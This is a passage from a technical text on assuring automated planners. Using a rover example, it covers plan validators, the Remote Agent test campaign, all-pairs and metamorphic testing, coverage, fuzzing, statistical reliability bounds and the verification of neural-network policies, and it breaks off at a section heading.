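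MrSPOCK's domain model did not contain every constraint, and the planner's solving code was supposed to enforce the rest. One of the constraints left to the code required two to five orbits between consecutive maintenance periods. Cesta and colleagues checked finished plans, found some that broke this rule, and traced the fault to the part of the planner that optimised the schedule. A validator that checked plans only against the domain model would have accepted those plans. The researchers fixed the problem by changing some optimisation parameters, and they believed it could have gone undetected for a long time without the check.

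A second team could write a complete model and validator, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together, and the researchers ran all the versions on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different people made mistakes on them.

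Suppose the rover's planner returns an incorrect plan for 1 problem in 1,000, and its validator would wrongly accept the plan for 1 in 1,000. If these errors are independent, an incorrect plan gets through for 1 problem in a million. Now suppose all the errors fall among the hardest 1% of problems, where each program is wrong one time in ten. Each still has an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000, but both fail together on 1 problem in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Engineers therefore cannot multiply the two rates unless they have evidence that the errors are independent.

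Philipp had separate agents write two checkers for most kinds of certificate, using different tools and data structures. When both run, a false certificate passes only if both wrongly accept it. But both checkers follow the same specification, so a mistake there would affect both, and he lists human review of the specification among the things users still have to trust. For a planner, basing the model and the validator's rules on separate sources of information helps more than having separate programmers write them. The model might come from design documents, for example, and the rules from a list of ways to damage the rover. Such a list is also much shorter than a second model and easier for specialists to review.

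### When the validator rejects a plan

A validator that rejects an incorrect plan cannot supply a correct one, so the rover is left without a plan, just as if the planner had run out of time. This does little harm when the rover can safely wait. When it cannot, rejecting a plan with a minor fault could be worse than carrying it out, so the engineers need to decide in advance which failed checks should stop the rover and what it should do next.

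Asking the planner again may not help unless something changes between attempts. A planner that always looks for the shortest plan will return the same unsafe four-action plan, because the fault is in its model. The software could pass the failed rule back to the planner as a new constraint, here that the arm must be stowed for each drive, and the next search would find the safe five-action plan. Some systems that pair a language model with a validator likewise send the validator's error messages back to the model. However, each new attempt takes time, and the added constraint may make the search harder or rule out every plan.

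The validator also cannot check anything when the planner returns no answer, and the planner can produce a certificate of unsolvability only if it finishes its search. The engineers have to run the planner and the validator together on many problems to learn how often the rover would be left without an acceptable plan.

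## Testing the planner on selected cases

The rover can start from any of 786 million safe states, and its operators can ask for samples from any of 1,023 sets of sites. That makes about 800 billion planning problems, of which a project might test a few thousand. The value of those tests depends on which problems the engineers select and whether they can recognize a wrong answer. The Remote Agent's developers faced both difficulties before it flew on Deep Space 1 in 1999, and their account of the testing is still one of the fullest for a planner that went on to control a real machine.

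### The Remote Agent planner's inputs

Smith and colleagues described each test input with 20 parameters. Some set the starting state, such as the direction the spacecraft pointed and whether its camera was working. Others set the goals, such as the number of asteroid images and the thrust level of the engine. The rest included when the plan had to start, how long the spacecraft needed for a turn, and the seed for the planner's random choices during its search.

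Many parameters had too many possible values to test, so a test engineer picked a few for each. The engineer chose values at which the planner's behaviour seemed likely to change, or a high, a middle and a low value when the engineer had no intuition about where that would happen. This left two to ten values per parameter, which still combine in about 30 billion ways.

Some of these combinations could not occur in flight. For example, after a plan failed, the executive always put the spacecraft into one of four idle states before requesting a new plan. The researchers gave the test generator three sets of constraints like this one, and it produced separate tests for each set. Without the constraints, analysts would have investigated failures on impossible inputs.

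### All pairs and all values

All-pairs testing relies on most bugs appearing when just one or two parameters take particular values. The tester selects cases so that any two values of different parameters occur together at least once. Take three of the rover's parameters, with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four cases are enough:

| Case | Brake at start | Battery level | Site to sample |
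|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | 90 | near |
| B | on | 20 | far |
| C | off | 90 | far |
| D | off | 20 | near |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. If the planner fails whenever the battery is low and the site is far away, case B reveals the fault. If it fails only when the brake is also off, it passes all four cases.

The reduction in test cases grows with the number of parameters. For k parameters with v values each, the number of cases is proportional to (v/2) log₂ k. Going from 20 parameters to 40 squares the number of combinations but adds only about 23% to the number of cases. According to Smith and colleagues, a few hundred cases are enough for a system with 80 or more parameters.

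The researchers also used a simpler design, which they called all-values. It starts from a baseline problem for which the planner is known to return a valid plan, and changes one parameter at a time until every selected value has appeared. If there are n parameters and parameter i has vᵢ values, the number of cases is:

1 + Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (vᵢ − 1)

The 1 in the formula counts the baseline case. For the values selected for the Remote Agent, the formula gives 54 cases before the constraints are applied.

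All-pairs cases already include every value, so the all-values cases add little new input. Their purpose was to make diagnosis easier. A failed all-values case differs from the baseline in only one parameter, while a failed all-pairs case differs in many, any of which could have caused the failure. When an all-pairs case failed, analysts first assumed that it had the same cause as a failed all-values case that shared a value with it. They looked further only if the case still failed after developers fixed that bug.

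### Two oracles

The test oracle for non-convergence only had to record whether the planner returned a plan within the time limit. The oracle for correctness took much more work. Feather and Smith (1999), in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, describe a program that loads a plan into a database and checks each constraint with a query. The domain model had more than 200 timing constraints. A translator turned them into queries automatically, so the testers could regenerate the oracle whenever the model changed. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

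Because these queries came from the model, the oracle could find errors in the model itself only by using the experts' separate requirements. The planner's language was too limited to express some rules directly, so modellers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several constraints. The query language could usually express the original rule, which let the oracle check whether plans made from those constraints still obeyed it.

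The testers wanted the oracle to report more than pass or fail. For a rule that an idle period must follow every period of thrusting, it listed the idle period it had found after each one. It also reported which constraints a plan had exercised. A plan without any thrusting satisfies the thrusting rule but provides no evidence about it. Similarly, the rover's plan "deploy arm, sample" includes no drives, so it provides no evidence that the arm is stowed during them.

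### What the campaign found

Smith and colleagues counted the bugs that each kind of test revealed:

| Kind of bug | Found by all-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Found in other ways | Share found by the two designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plans | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interfaces | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |

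Together, the two designs found 88% of the non-convergence and correctness bugs, but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. The others were found in 22 interface tests or by chance during development. These figures include only known bugs, so the true shares could be lower.

The all-pairs cases were most useful for finding non-convergence bugs, adding 12 to the 20 that the all-values cases had found. Smith and colleagues suggest that several constraints often combine to prevent the planner from finding a plan, so changing a single value is less likely to reveal the problem.

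All-pairs testing missed at least one bug that depended on three parameters: the engine's start-up time, the time left until the next period for navigation images, and the time the spacecraft needed to turn from its thrusting direction to the first asteroid. The researchers found it by luck during integration. Testing all combinations of three parameters might have missed it too, because it depended on specific values that the engineer might not have selected.

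They recommended deriving such values from an equation that relates the parameters. Suppose the rover has to drive for 25 minutes and then spend 4 minutes deploying its arm before a radio contact. The informative tests put the contact just before, at and just after minute 29. Testing a low, a middle and a high value, such as 10, 60 and 120 minutes, would miss all three.

### Why there were only 289 cases

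Running and analysing 289 cases took about six work-weeks, but the runs themselves took only about half a day of work. Updating and debugging the cases and tools took three weeks, largely because the planner's inputs and interfaces changed with every release, sometimes without notice. After an unnoticed change, a case could run with the wrong inputs and pass when the intended case would have failed.

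Most of the remaining time went on diagnosis. In a typical cycle, analysts took eight to ten working days to find out why the planner had returned no plan, but only two or three to diagnose incorrect plans. An incorrect plan contains the offending actions, and the oracle identified them. When there was no plan, analysts had to look for excessive backtracking in a record of the search, or compare the search with that of a similar case that had converged.

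To keep the number of cases manageable, the researchers tested only variations of the two sets of goals they expected to use in flight. Then, at the last minute, the project shortened the main scenario from six days to two and dropped five goals. The paper reports in one place that this change exposed no new bugs, and in another that the tighter schedule caused new cases in which the planner failed to converge. Either way, the earlier tests had provided little evidence about such a schedule.

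Smith and colleagues estimated that describing any scenario with up to three goals of each type would require 140 parameters. With three values for each parameter, all-pairs testing would take 175 cases. All-values testing would take 884, because its number of cases grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But many of the resulting sets of goals would be impossible to achieve, and identifying them is at least as hard as planning.

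Once the flight scenario was final, the researchers identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 cases at, near and between these times and found two more bugs. These tests also produced the estimate that the planner would find no plan at 0.5% of start times. This figure is presumably the share of the whole period that the failures covered, assuming the planner behaves the same way at all times between one of the 25 start times and the next. It cannot be the share of cases that failed, because a single failure among 88 cases would be 1.1%.

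The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective measure of its reliability. They thought the tests had probably left gaps, which they also could not measure.

### Coverage of the domain model

For ordinary software, testers often measure coverage as the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. This is less informative for a planner, because its search engine runs much of the same code whatever the domain model contains. Smith and colleagues wanted measures based on the domain model, and suggested three:

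- *Constraints exercised.* The tests should use every constraint in every form the model allows. The rover has 90 possible drives between its ten sites, and each would have to appear in some plan.
- *Interacting goals.* If two kinds of goal both use power, the tests should demand too much power with several goals of one kind, with several of the other, and with a mixture.
- *Slack.* The tests should include start times at which the spare time between activities runs out. The 88 cases around the boundary times were a manual version of this.

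Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, in *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, developed a measure based on the requirements instead. They adapted a criterion that the aviation industry applies to its most critical software, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. One of their examples is a flight rule that all of a rover's instruments must be stowed while it moves, which is almost the same as the requirement for the rover in this example. Three tests cover it:

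| Test: find a plan in which the rover... | What the test exercises | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| drives with its arm stowed | The rule holds only because the arm is stowed | A plan |
| stands still with its arm deployed | The rule holds only because the rover is not driving | A plan |
| drives with its arm deployed | The rule is broken | No plan |

A rover standing still with its arm stowed would satisfy the rule for two reasons, so that case would test neither. The first test exposes a model in which the rover can never drive, and the last exposes the faulty model that lets the rover release its brake with the arm out.

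Each test becomes an additional goal, so the planner itself can run it. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009) automated the translation of tests into goals in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, and tried it on a rover domain from a planning competition. At the time, NASA engineers wrote such tests by hand, with no guarantee of coverage.

In one example, the planner found no plan for a test that covered every location, but found one when the test named a single location. Engineers could mistake such a failure for an error in the domain model, but here the model contained no error and the particular planning problem was the cause. It is more dangerous to mistake a failure for confirmation that the model is safe. Engineers may do this if the planner stops searching on the last test in the table although an unsafe plan exists. To rule out an unsafe plan, they need a complete search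 or a certificate that no plan exists.

It is still unclear whether higher coverage finds more defects in planners. Smith and colleagues warned that this connection was an assumption and called for data from several projects. The PDVer work demonstrated its method on examples but did not count defects. Evidence from related software gives reason for caution. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) compared random testing of learned policies with and without guidance from a coverage measure. In all but one of the case studies with the corrected code, unguided testing found more faults, partly because computing coverage left less time to run tests.

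*How We Built Cedar* (2024), which describes a language for writing access permissions, reports that one test generator reached every line of the relevant code, but many of its inputs tested only the error handling. Coverage is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for scoring a set of tests. If no test plan includes a drive to site 9, the engineers know what to add, but even a set of plans that includes every drive doesn't tell them how many bugs remain.

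### Random problems and second opinions

Engineers who select cases by hand test only what they think of. In fuzzing, a program generates large numbers of inputs at random, including combinations nobody would have chosen. *PDDLFuse* (2024) generates entire domain models, with settings for their complexity, and tries to solve them with the planner Fast Downward. Existing planners could solve only a limited share, which the researchers took as evidence that the domains were complex. For anyone testing a planner, this result is ambiguous, because the unsolved problems may have no solution, they may be too hard to solve within the time limit, or the planner may have a bug.

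Crashes are easy to recognize, and a plan validator can check any plan the planner returns. Even very small problems can reveal such faults. SWI-Prolog's documentation page *Test Domains* describes tests that each use one feature of PDDL, such as a problem with three blocks to stack. Some planners lacked advertised features, and others crashed, could not read the input properly or returned no plan.

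A planner's claim that no plan exists, or that its plan is the shortest, is harder to check. In differential testing, engineers give several planners the same problem and look for disagreements. Suppose one planner returns the rover's five-action plan for site 4 and another reports that no plan exists. If a validator accepts the plan, the second planner is wrong. If both return valid plans and guarantee that they are the shortest, but one plan has five actions and the other seven, the planner that returned seven is wrong. A planner that runs out of time has made no false claim, but it is too slow for that problem.

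*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to find out whether the agent or the environment caused a failure. Its tool, AIProbe, varies the environment and the task by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and draws a value from every slice. A separate search-based planner then attempts each task. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, the agent is at fault. If the planner also finds no solution, the task may be impossible in that environment, although the planner could have missed a solution because of its own limits.

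The Cedar developers ran their production code and a formal model of the language on the same inputs and compared the results. These comparisons and random tests of general properties found 21 bugs, including one in an outside library for reading internet addresses. The tests missed other bugs, and they could not find any that required inputs the test generators couldn't produce. Agreement between planners is also limited evidence that they are correct, since their errors may not be independent.

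Testers can use certificates to check a planner's answers instead of comparing them with another planner's. Paxian and Biere fuzz MaxSAT solvers, which work on an optimization version of the SAT problem. When a solver can produce a proof, a checker uses it to verify that the solver's best solution is optimal. Testers could use the same method for planners that produce certificates of optimality or unsolvability, even on problems whose answers nobody knows.

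Differential testing can also vary the model instead of the planner. *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* (2020) considers an attacker who makes subtle changes to a domain model to slow planners down. It describes several kinds of flaw that model validation cannot detect and measures their effect on a range of planners. Engineers therefore have reason to repeat their convergence tests after any edit to the model, even one that leaves the set of valid plans unchanged.

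### A metamorphic test for the rover

Metamorphic testing needs only one planner and no known answer. The tester changes a problem in a way that has a predictable effect on the answer, and checks whether the planner's two answers are related as they should be. This expected relation is called a metamorphic relation. If the rover's planner guarantees the shortest plan, several relations must hold:

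| Change to the problem | Effect on the length of the shortest plan |
|---|---|
| Rename the sites | None |
| Raise the starting battery level | Same or shorter |
| Add another site to sample | Same or longer |
| Remove a precondition | Same or shorter |

Suppose a programming error makes the planner compare battery levels as text, character by character, so that it ranks 9 above 30. The rover is at site 1 with its brake on, and the drive to site 4 needs 30 levels. With the battery at 9, the planner wrongly accepts the charge as sufficient and returns a five-action plan to take the sample. With the battery at 20, it correctly rejects the charge as too low and adds a recharge, returning a six-action plan. But any plan that works from level 9 also works from level 20, so extra charge cannot make the shortest plan longer. The tester can therefore tell that at least one answer is wrong without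 knowing the correct length of either plan.

A validator would also reject the plan from level 9, unless it made the same mistake in comparing numbers. Other faults leave the plan valid, so a validator would not detect them. Suppose the planner returns a valid seven-action plan for the original problem, with the battery at 80. The tester applies one action, "release brake", and asks for a plan from the resulting state. The planner returns a plan with four actions. Adding "release brake" to the start gives a five-action plan for the original problem, so seven was not the minimum.

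In general, if c(s) is the length of the shortest plan from state s, and d(s, t) is the number of actions in some route from s to t, then:

c(s) ≤ d(s, t) + c(t)

A violation proves that the planner did not return the shortest plan from s, but a planner can pass without returning shortest plans. For example, a planner that added two useless actions to every plan would return seven actions instead of five from s, and six instead of four from the next state. It would pass because 7 ≤ 1 + 6.

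The relation must also hold in the domain model, or the test will produce false alarms. "More charge never hurts" is true for the rover, but "more fuel never hurts" would be false for a machine whose tank can overflow. If a planner does not guarantee the shortest plan, a violation shows only that it could have found a shorter one.

### Faults found in real planners

*Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) automates tests of this last kind. A planner has far too many states to try each as a new starting point, so the paper's tool, MorphinPlan, selects starting states by mutation testing, which puts small deliberate faults into a program and checks which tests expose them. MorphinPlan then tests the real planner from the states that exposed the faults. It found non-optimal plans from existing planners as well as from the deliberately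 damaged ones.

In multi-agent path finding, a planner has to route many robots through a warehouse or similar space without collisions. *MET-MAPF* (2025) defines ten metamorphic relations for such planners, because a plan can bring every robot to its destination safely and still send one on a needlessly long route. *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi-Agent Path Finding Algorithms* (Luxia Lin, Xudong Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines such relations with fuzzing. Its tool, MAPFFuzz, changes the map and the robots' positions together, checks that the new problem can be solved, and favours varied cases when choosing what to change next.

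In tests of four recent planners with 100 robots on maps of 128 by 128 cells, MAPFFuzz found more than 400 cases per planner in which the solution was over 25% worse than it should have been. It also found 37 scenarios that one of the planners, LaCAM\*, could not solve even with 30 seconds of parallel computation. Some planners of this kind deliberately sacrifice quality for speed, so a long route does not necessarily indicate a programming error. The 37 unsolved scenarios matter more for assurance, because the robots would have had no plan even though one existed.

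*Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* describes tests of the program Panasonic uses to assign orders to delivery robots in the Japanese town of Fujisawa. The testers simulated each scenario in its original and altered forms and compared the results, because nobody knew the best schedule for a given day.

The same relations apply to planners based on neural networks. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated household robot that took 367 steps to reach a toilet. The robot took 113 steps when given an intermediate destination, which should never shorten the route. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* describes how to automate the design of such tests for learned policies, and *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers,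 Eisenhut and Hoffmann) compares a policy with others from its own training.

Engineers cannot easily tell in advance which of these methods would suit their planner. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) examined how researchers had evaluated ten well-known metamorphic testing methods for various kinds of software. The researchers had counted the bugs found in every case, and no measure that engineers could apply beforehand was in wide use. The rover's engineers could compare the methods themselves by putting known faults, such as the missing precondition on the brake, into copies of the planner and the domain model and counting how many each method detects. The result would depend on how closely those faults resembled the real ones.

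The number of faults found also can't be converted into a failure rate. MAPFFuzz looks for problems that planners handle badly, so its 400 cases per planner can't be used to estimate how often a planner in a warehouse would produce a route that is 25% too long. The Remote Agent's all-pairs cases have the same limitation, because they gave rare combinations of values as much weight as common ones. To estimate how often a planner will fail in use, engineers need test problems drawn in the same proportions as the requests it will receive.

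## What a number of successful runs can show

Suppose the rover's engineers draw 300 planning problems at random, in the proportions operators will send them. The planner returns a plan in time for every problem, and every plan passes its checks. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a planner that fails on one problem in 500 would more often than not get through 300 without a failure. But the engineers can calculate which failure rates the result makes implausible.

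### The bound for runs without a failure

Let p be the probability that a run fails, and assume that it is the same for every run and that the runs are independent. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The same calculation works for a failure rate per hour if n is the number of hours:

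| Evidence without a failure | Upper bound, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 runs | 1% of runs |
| 10,000 runs | 0.03% of runs |
| 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | one failure per billion hours |

The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The probability that the rover's planner is better than the bound also depends on what the engineers knew about it beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

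A good planner can easily fail such a test. If the limit is 1% and the planner's true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits the probabilities of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one before it calculates the number of tests. The engineers would need about 1,950 runs, with up to 12 failures allowed, to give the planner with a 0.5% failure rate about a four in five chance of passing.

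The bound also assumes that the test oracle detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound from 300 apparently successful runs doubles to 2%.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. If testers run one copy, the expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

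The bugs that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the same target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

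Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing. An observer would therefore have to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini thought better statistics could not make up for this shortage of evidence.

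*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, recommends probabilistic testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Planners have the advantage of receiving fewer inputs than the flight controls that Butler and Finelli had in mind, which process ten or more a second. Their paper acknowledges that a system that receives few inputs and can be tested quickly is a partial exception to its argument. Suppose the rover needs one plan a day and the limit is one incorrect plan per billion hours. Then at most one in about 42 million plans can be incorrect, and the engineers need 125 million successful runs. If each run takes a minute, 1,000 computers would finish in 87 days.

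But these runs would test only the planner's answers, not whether the battery figures are right or the arm jams. The engineers would also need to know how often each kind of request occurs, even those that occur once in tens of millions, and no project has such data.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on a very low failure rate. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed engineers to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A planner would need about 30,000 successful runs to support that figure, which is realistic for many projects.

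### How much prior evidence can save

Engineers usually know something about a planner before they test it. They may have proved that the rover's model never allows it to drive with its arm extended, and may know how earlier planners from the same team performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it after each run.

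Nobody can justify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. Engineers may have grounds to be 90% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, but not to say how the probability is spread above and below that figure. With few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on these unsupported details.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statement that the engineers can defend. It considers every prior that agrees with the statement and reports the lowest final confidence that any of them gives. Suppose the engineers are θ sure that the failure rate is at most ε, and want to claim that it is at most b, a less demanding limit. Zhao and colleagues prove that after n runs without a failure, the confidence is at least:

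θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The worst prior places all of the probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining probability just above b. Under this prior, a good planner is as likely to fail, and a bad one as likely to pass, as the statement permits.

For the rover, let θ be 90%, ε one in 10,000 and b one in 1,000. The odds that the planner is good start at 9 to 1. A planner at ε completes 830 runs without a failure with probability 0.920, and one at b does so with probability 0.436. The first is 2.11 times as likely, so the odds rise to 19 to 1, which is 95%. The number of runs depends strongly on the prior confidence:

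| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Successful runs needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Classical bound, no prior | 2,995 |

Prior evidence reduces the number of runs needed only if it is fairly strong. Zhao and colleagues also found this for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure in advance that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, but one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. No number of miles supports a claim that the rate is lower than the one named in the prior, because the assessor has given no reason to believe it is.

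The engineers therefore have to explain where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for judging a development method by its record. If nothing was known about the method's success rate beforehand, then after n successes in n projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, eight successful planners out of eight would justify 90%, provided that the new planner is similar enough to the earlier ones. They doubt that anyone can measure such similarity for software.

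One failure can undo the saving. Suppose the engineers also assume that every planner of this kind fails at least once in a million requests on average. If one run fails, they need about 7,660 runs in total instead of 830. The classical method would need 4,740 after one failure. The worst-case prior now gives a good planner a failure rate of one in a million, so a failure strongly suggests that the planner is bad. Without an assumed minimum failure rate, no number of later successes would restore the engineers' confidence.

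The confidence that successful runs support also depends on the type of any failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a car's safety monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the assessor set a lower bound on the total failure rate but not on the rate of each type, a single failure of known type permanently removed all confidence. When the analysis ignored the type, a modest number of further successes appeared to restore confidence. The rover's records should therefore show whether each failure was an incorrect plan or a missing one.

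### Where planners break the assumptions

The classical and conservative Bayesian bounds, as calculated here, both require a random sample of actual requests. Test engineers usually choose cases deliberately, as they did for the Remote Agent. Suppose 5% of the rover's requests arrive at dusk with a low battery, and the planner fails on half of these and on nothing else. If none of 300 hand-picked cases combines dusk with a low battery, all 300 pass, even though the planner fails on 2.5% of requests. A random sample of 300 requests would have only about a one in 2,000 chance of passing without a failure.

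Choosing difficult cases may not make the estimate cautious, because the engineers may be wrong about which cases are difficult. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) raises this problem for self-driving cars, which developers often test in selected high-risk situations. It argues that basic questions about when to stop testing and how much risk remains are still open. In its models, neither testing in selected situations nor driving ordinary miles is always better.

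Successive replans also break the assumption of independence. A rover that replans 20 times a day starts each search from nearly the same place, with the same map and the same remaining goals. If all 20 plans tend to succeed or fail together, 300 successful plans amount to 15 independent trials, one per day. The bound on the failure rate is then 18% of days instead of 1% of plans. The same caution applies to a count of scheduling cycles in operation, such as the one for the planner on NASA's Perseverance rover.

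*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure can change the chance that the next run fails. Salako and Muhammad show that with even slight doubt about independence, the conservative confidence can rise at first as successes accumulate, but eventually fall towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean that the system is reliable or that it has stayed in easy conditions, and we can't tell which from the data. The engineers can reduce the problem by drawing test problems separately from many days and sites.

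The mix of goals can change after deployment. Suppose 270 of the 300 test problems involved sampling nearby sites and 30 involved sampling distant ones. Once the rover has sampled the nearby sites, only the 30 distant cases resemble the requests it still receives, and they support a bound of 9.5%. If the engineers recorded the category of each test, they can at least recalculate the bound when the mix changes.

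Old evidence keeps some value if the new conditions are probably no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure gave about as much evidence as 120 in summer, and further winter driving added less and less.

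A repaired planner is a new system, so runs from before the repair don't count toward its bound. Suppose the planner fails on run 250 of 300, the engineers fix the bug, and the remaining 50 runs succeed. The bound for the repaired version is then 5.8%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, since it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how far evidence carries over from one version to the next. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles in the earlier example. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs 19 million more miles without a fatality. One who is 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. There was strong direct evidence that the old version met its goal, while the case for the new one rests only on the comparison. Engineers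 who update a planner every month may never collect enough runs on any one version, unless they can rerun a large random sample automatically after each change.

### Sampling rare failures on purpose

When failures are rare, most random runs reveal little. Importance sampling draws more of the cases in which failures are likely, and then corrects for having done so. If case xᵢ has probability f(xᵢ) in use and probability g(xᵢ) in the test, the estimated failure rate is:

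(1/n) × the sum of f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ) over the runs that failed

Suppose requests at dusk with a low battery make up one in 1,000 of the rover's requests, and the planner fails on a tenth of them and on no others. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. If the engineers run 1,000 tests and draw half from this group, they should see about 50 failures. Each counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000, matching the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 runs for the same precision.

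The engineers have to know in advance how common the group is in use and where the failures are. If dusk requests really make up one in 100, the estimate is ten times too low, however many tests they run. Suppose the planner also fails on one in 2,000 of all other requests, which raises the true rate to six in 10,000. The 500 ordinary tests would miss this second fault 78% of the time, and the engineers would then report a rate six times too low with apparently good precision.

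Adaptive methods use earlier test results to search for the dangerous region. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of tests, finds those that came closest to failing, and draws the next batch from similar cases. Another approach splits a rare failure into more common stages. For example, if one request in ten takes the planner over 20 minutes, one in ten of those takes over 40, and one in ten of those exceeds the one-hour limit, the planner fails to converge on one request in 1,000. The engineers can estimate each proportion from a few hundred runs, as long as they generate the slow requests with the right relative frequencies.

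According to Salako and Muhammad, methods for speeding up the search for rare events typically require a complete prior, detailed failure data or a validated simulation. Adaptive methods also need a measure of how close a run came to failing, such as search time for non-convergence or remaining battery level for running out of charge. Many programming errors cause failures without any measurable warning. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures are caused by specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not by a gradual increase in stress. A planner that mishandles one combination of site and battery level may return perfect plans for all the neighbouring ones, leaving no near misses to guide the search.

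## Learned policies and language models as planners

A planner that searches applies an action only where the domain model allows it, and returns a plan only after reaching a state that satisfies the goal. A trained neural network can choose the rover's actions without checking either condition. Such a network is a policy, a rule that picks the next action in any state. It would take the rover's site, battery level and 20 facts as inputs and compute a score for each of 16 actions, which are the six that keep the rover at its current site and a drive to each of the ten sites. The rover carries out the action with the highest score, and the network then scores the actions again in the new state.

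A network can give its highest score to an action whose preconditions do not hold, such as deploying the arm with the brake off. Developers often add an applicability filter, which excludes actions that the domain model forbids in the current state. Every sequence of actions is then one the model allows, so the seven-row proof about the brake and the arm covers any network behind such a filter, however badly trained.

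The filter does not help with a requirement that the domain model leaves out. It also cannot make the rover reach its goal, since a network could set and release the brake forever without violating a precondition. To check either of these, engineers have to examine the network itself.

### Checking a single decision

Suppose the rover's battery must never fall below level 20, because the heaters need that charge overnight. Each drive uses 30 levels, and the domain model allows a drive from any level of 30 or more. A drive from level 49 would end at 19, so meeting the requirement depends on whether the network recharges the battery in time.

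*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls the simplest check step-wise verification. It tests whether the network picks an unsafe action in a given state or region of states, without considering what happens later. Here the region is every state with a battery level from 30 to 49, and the unsafe action is a drive. A verifier can pass this range through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value each neuron could produce. If the highest possible score for any drive is below the lowest possible score for recharging, the network never drives from those levels. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the two extremes may never occur in the same state.

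Existing network verifiers can do this without a model of the rover, but someone has to know in advance which decisions are unsafe. That is easy for a drive from level 49, but much harder when a choice that looks harmless leads to trouble ten actions later.

### Predicate abstraction for a network

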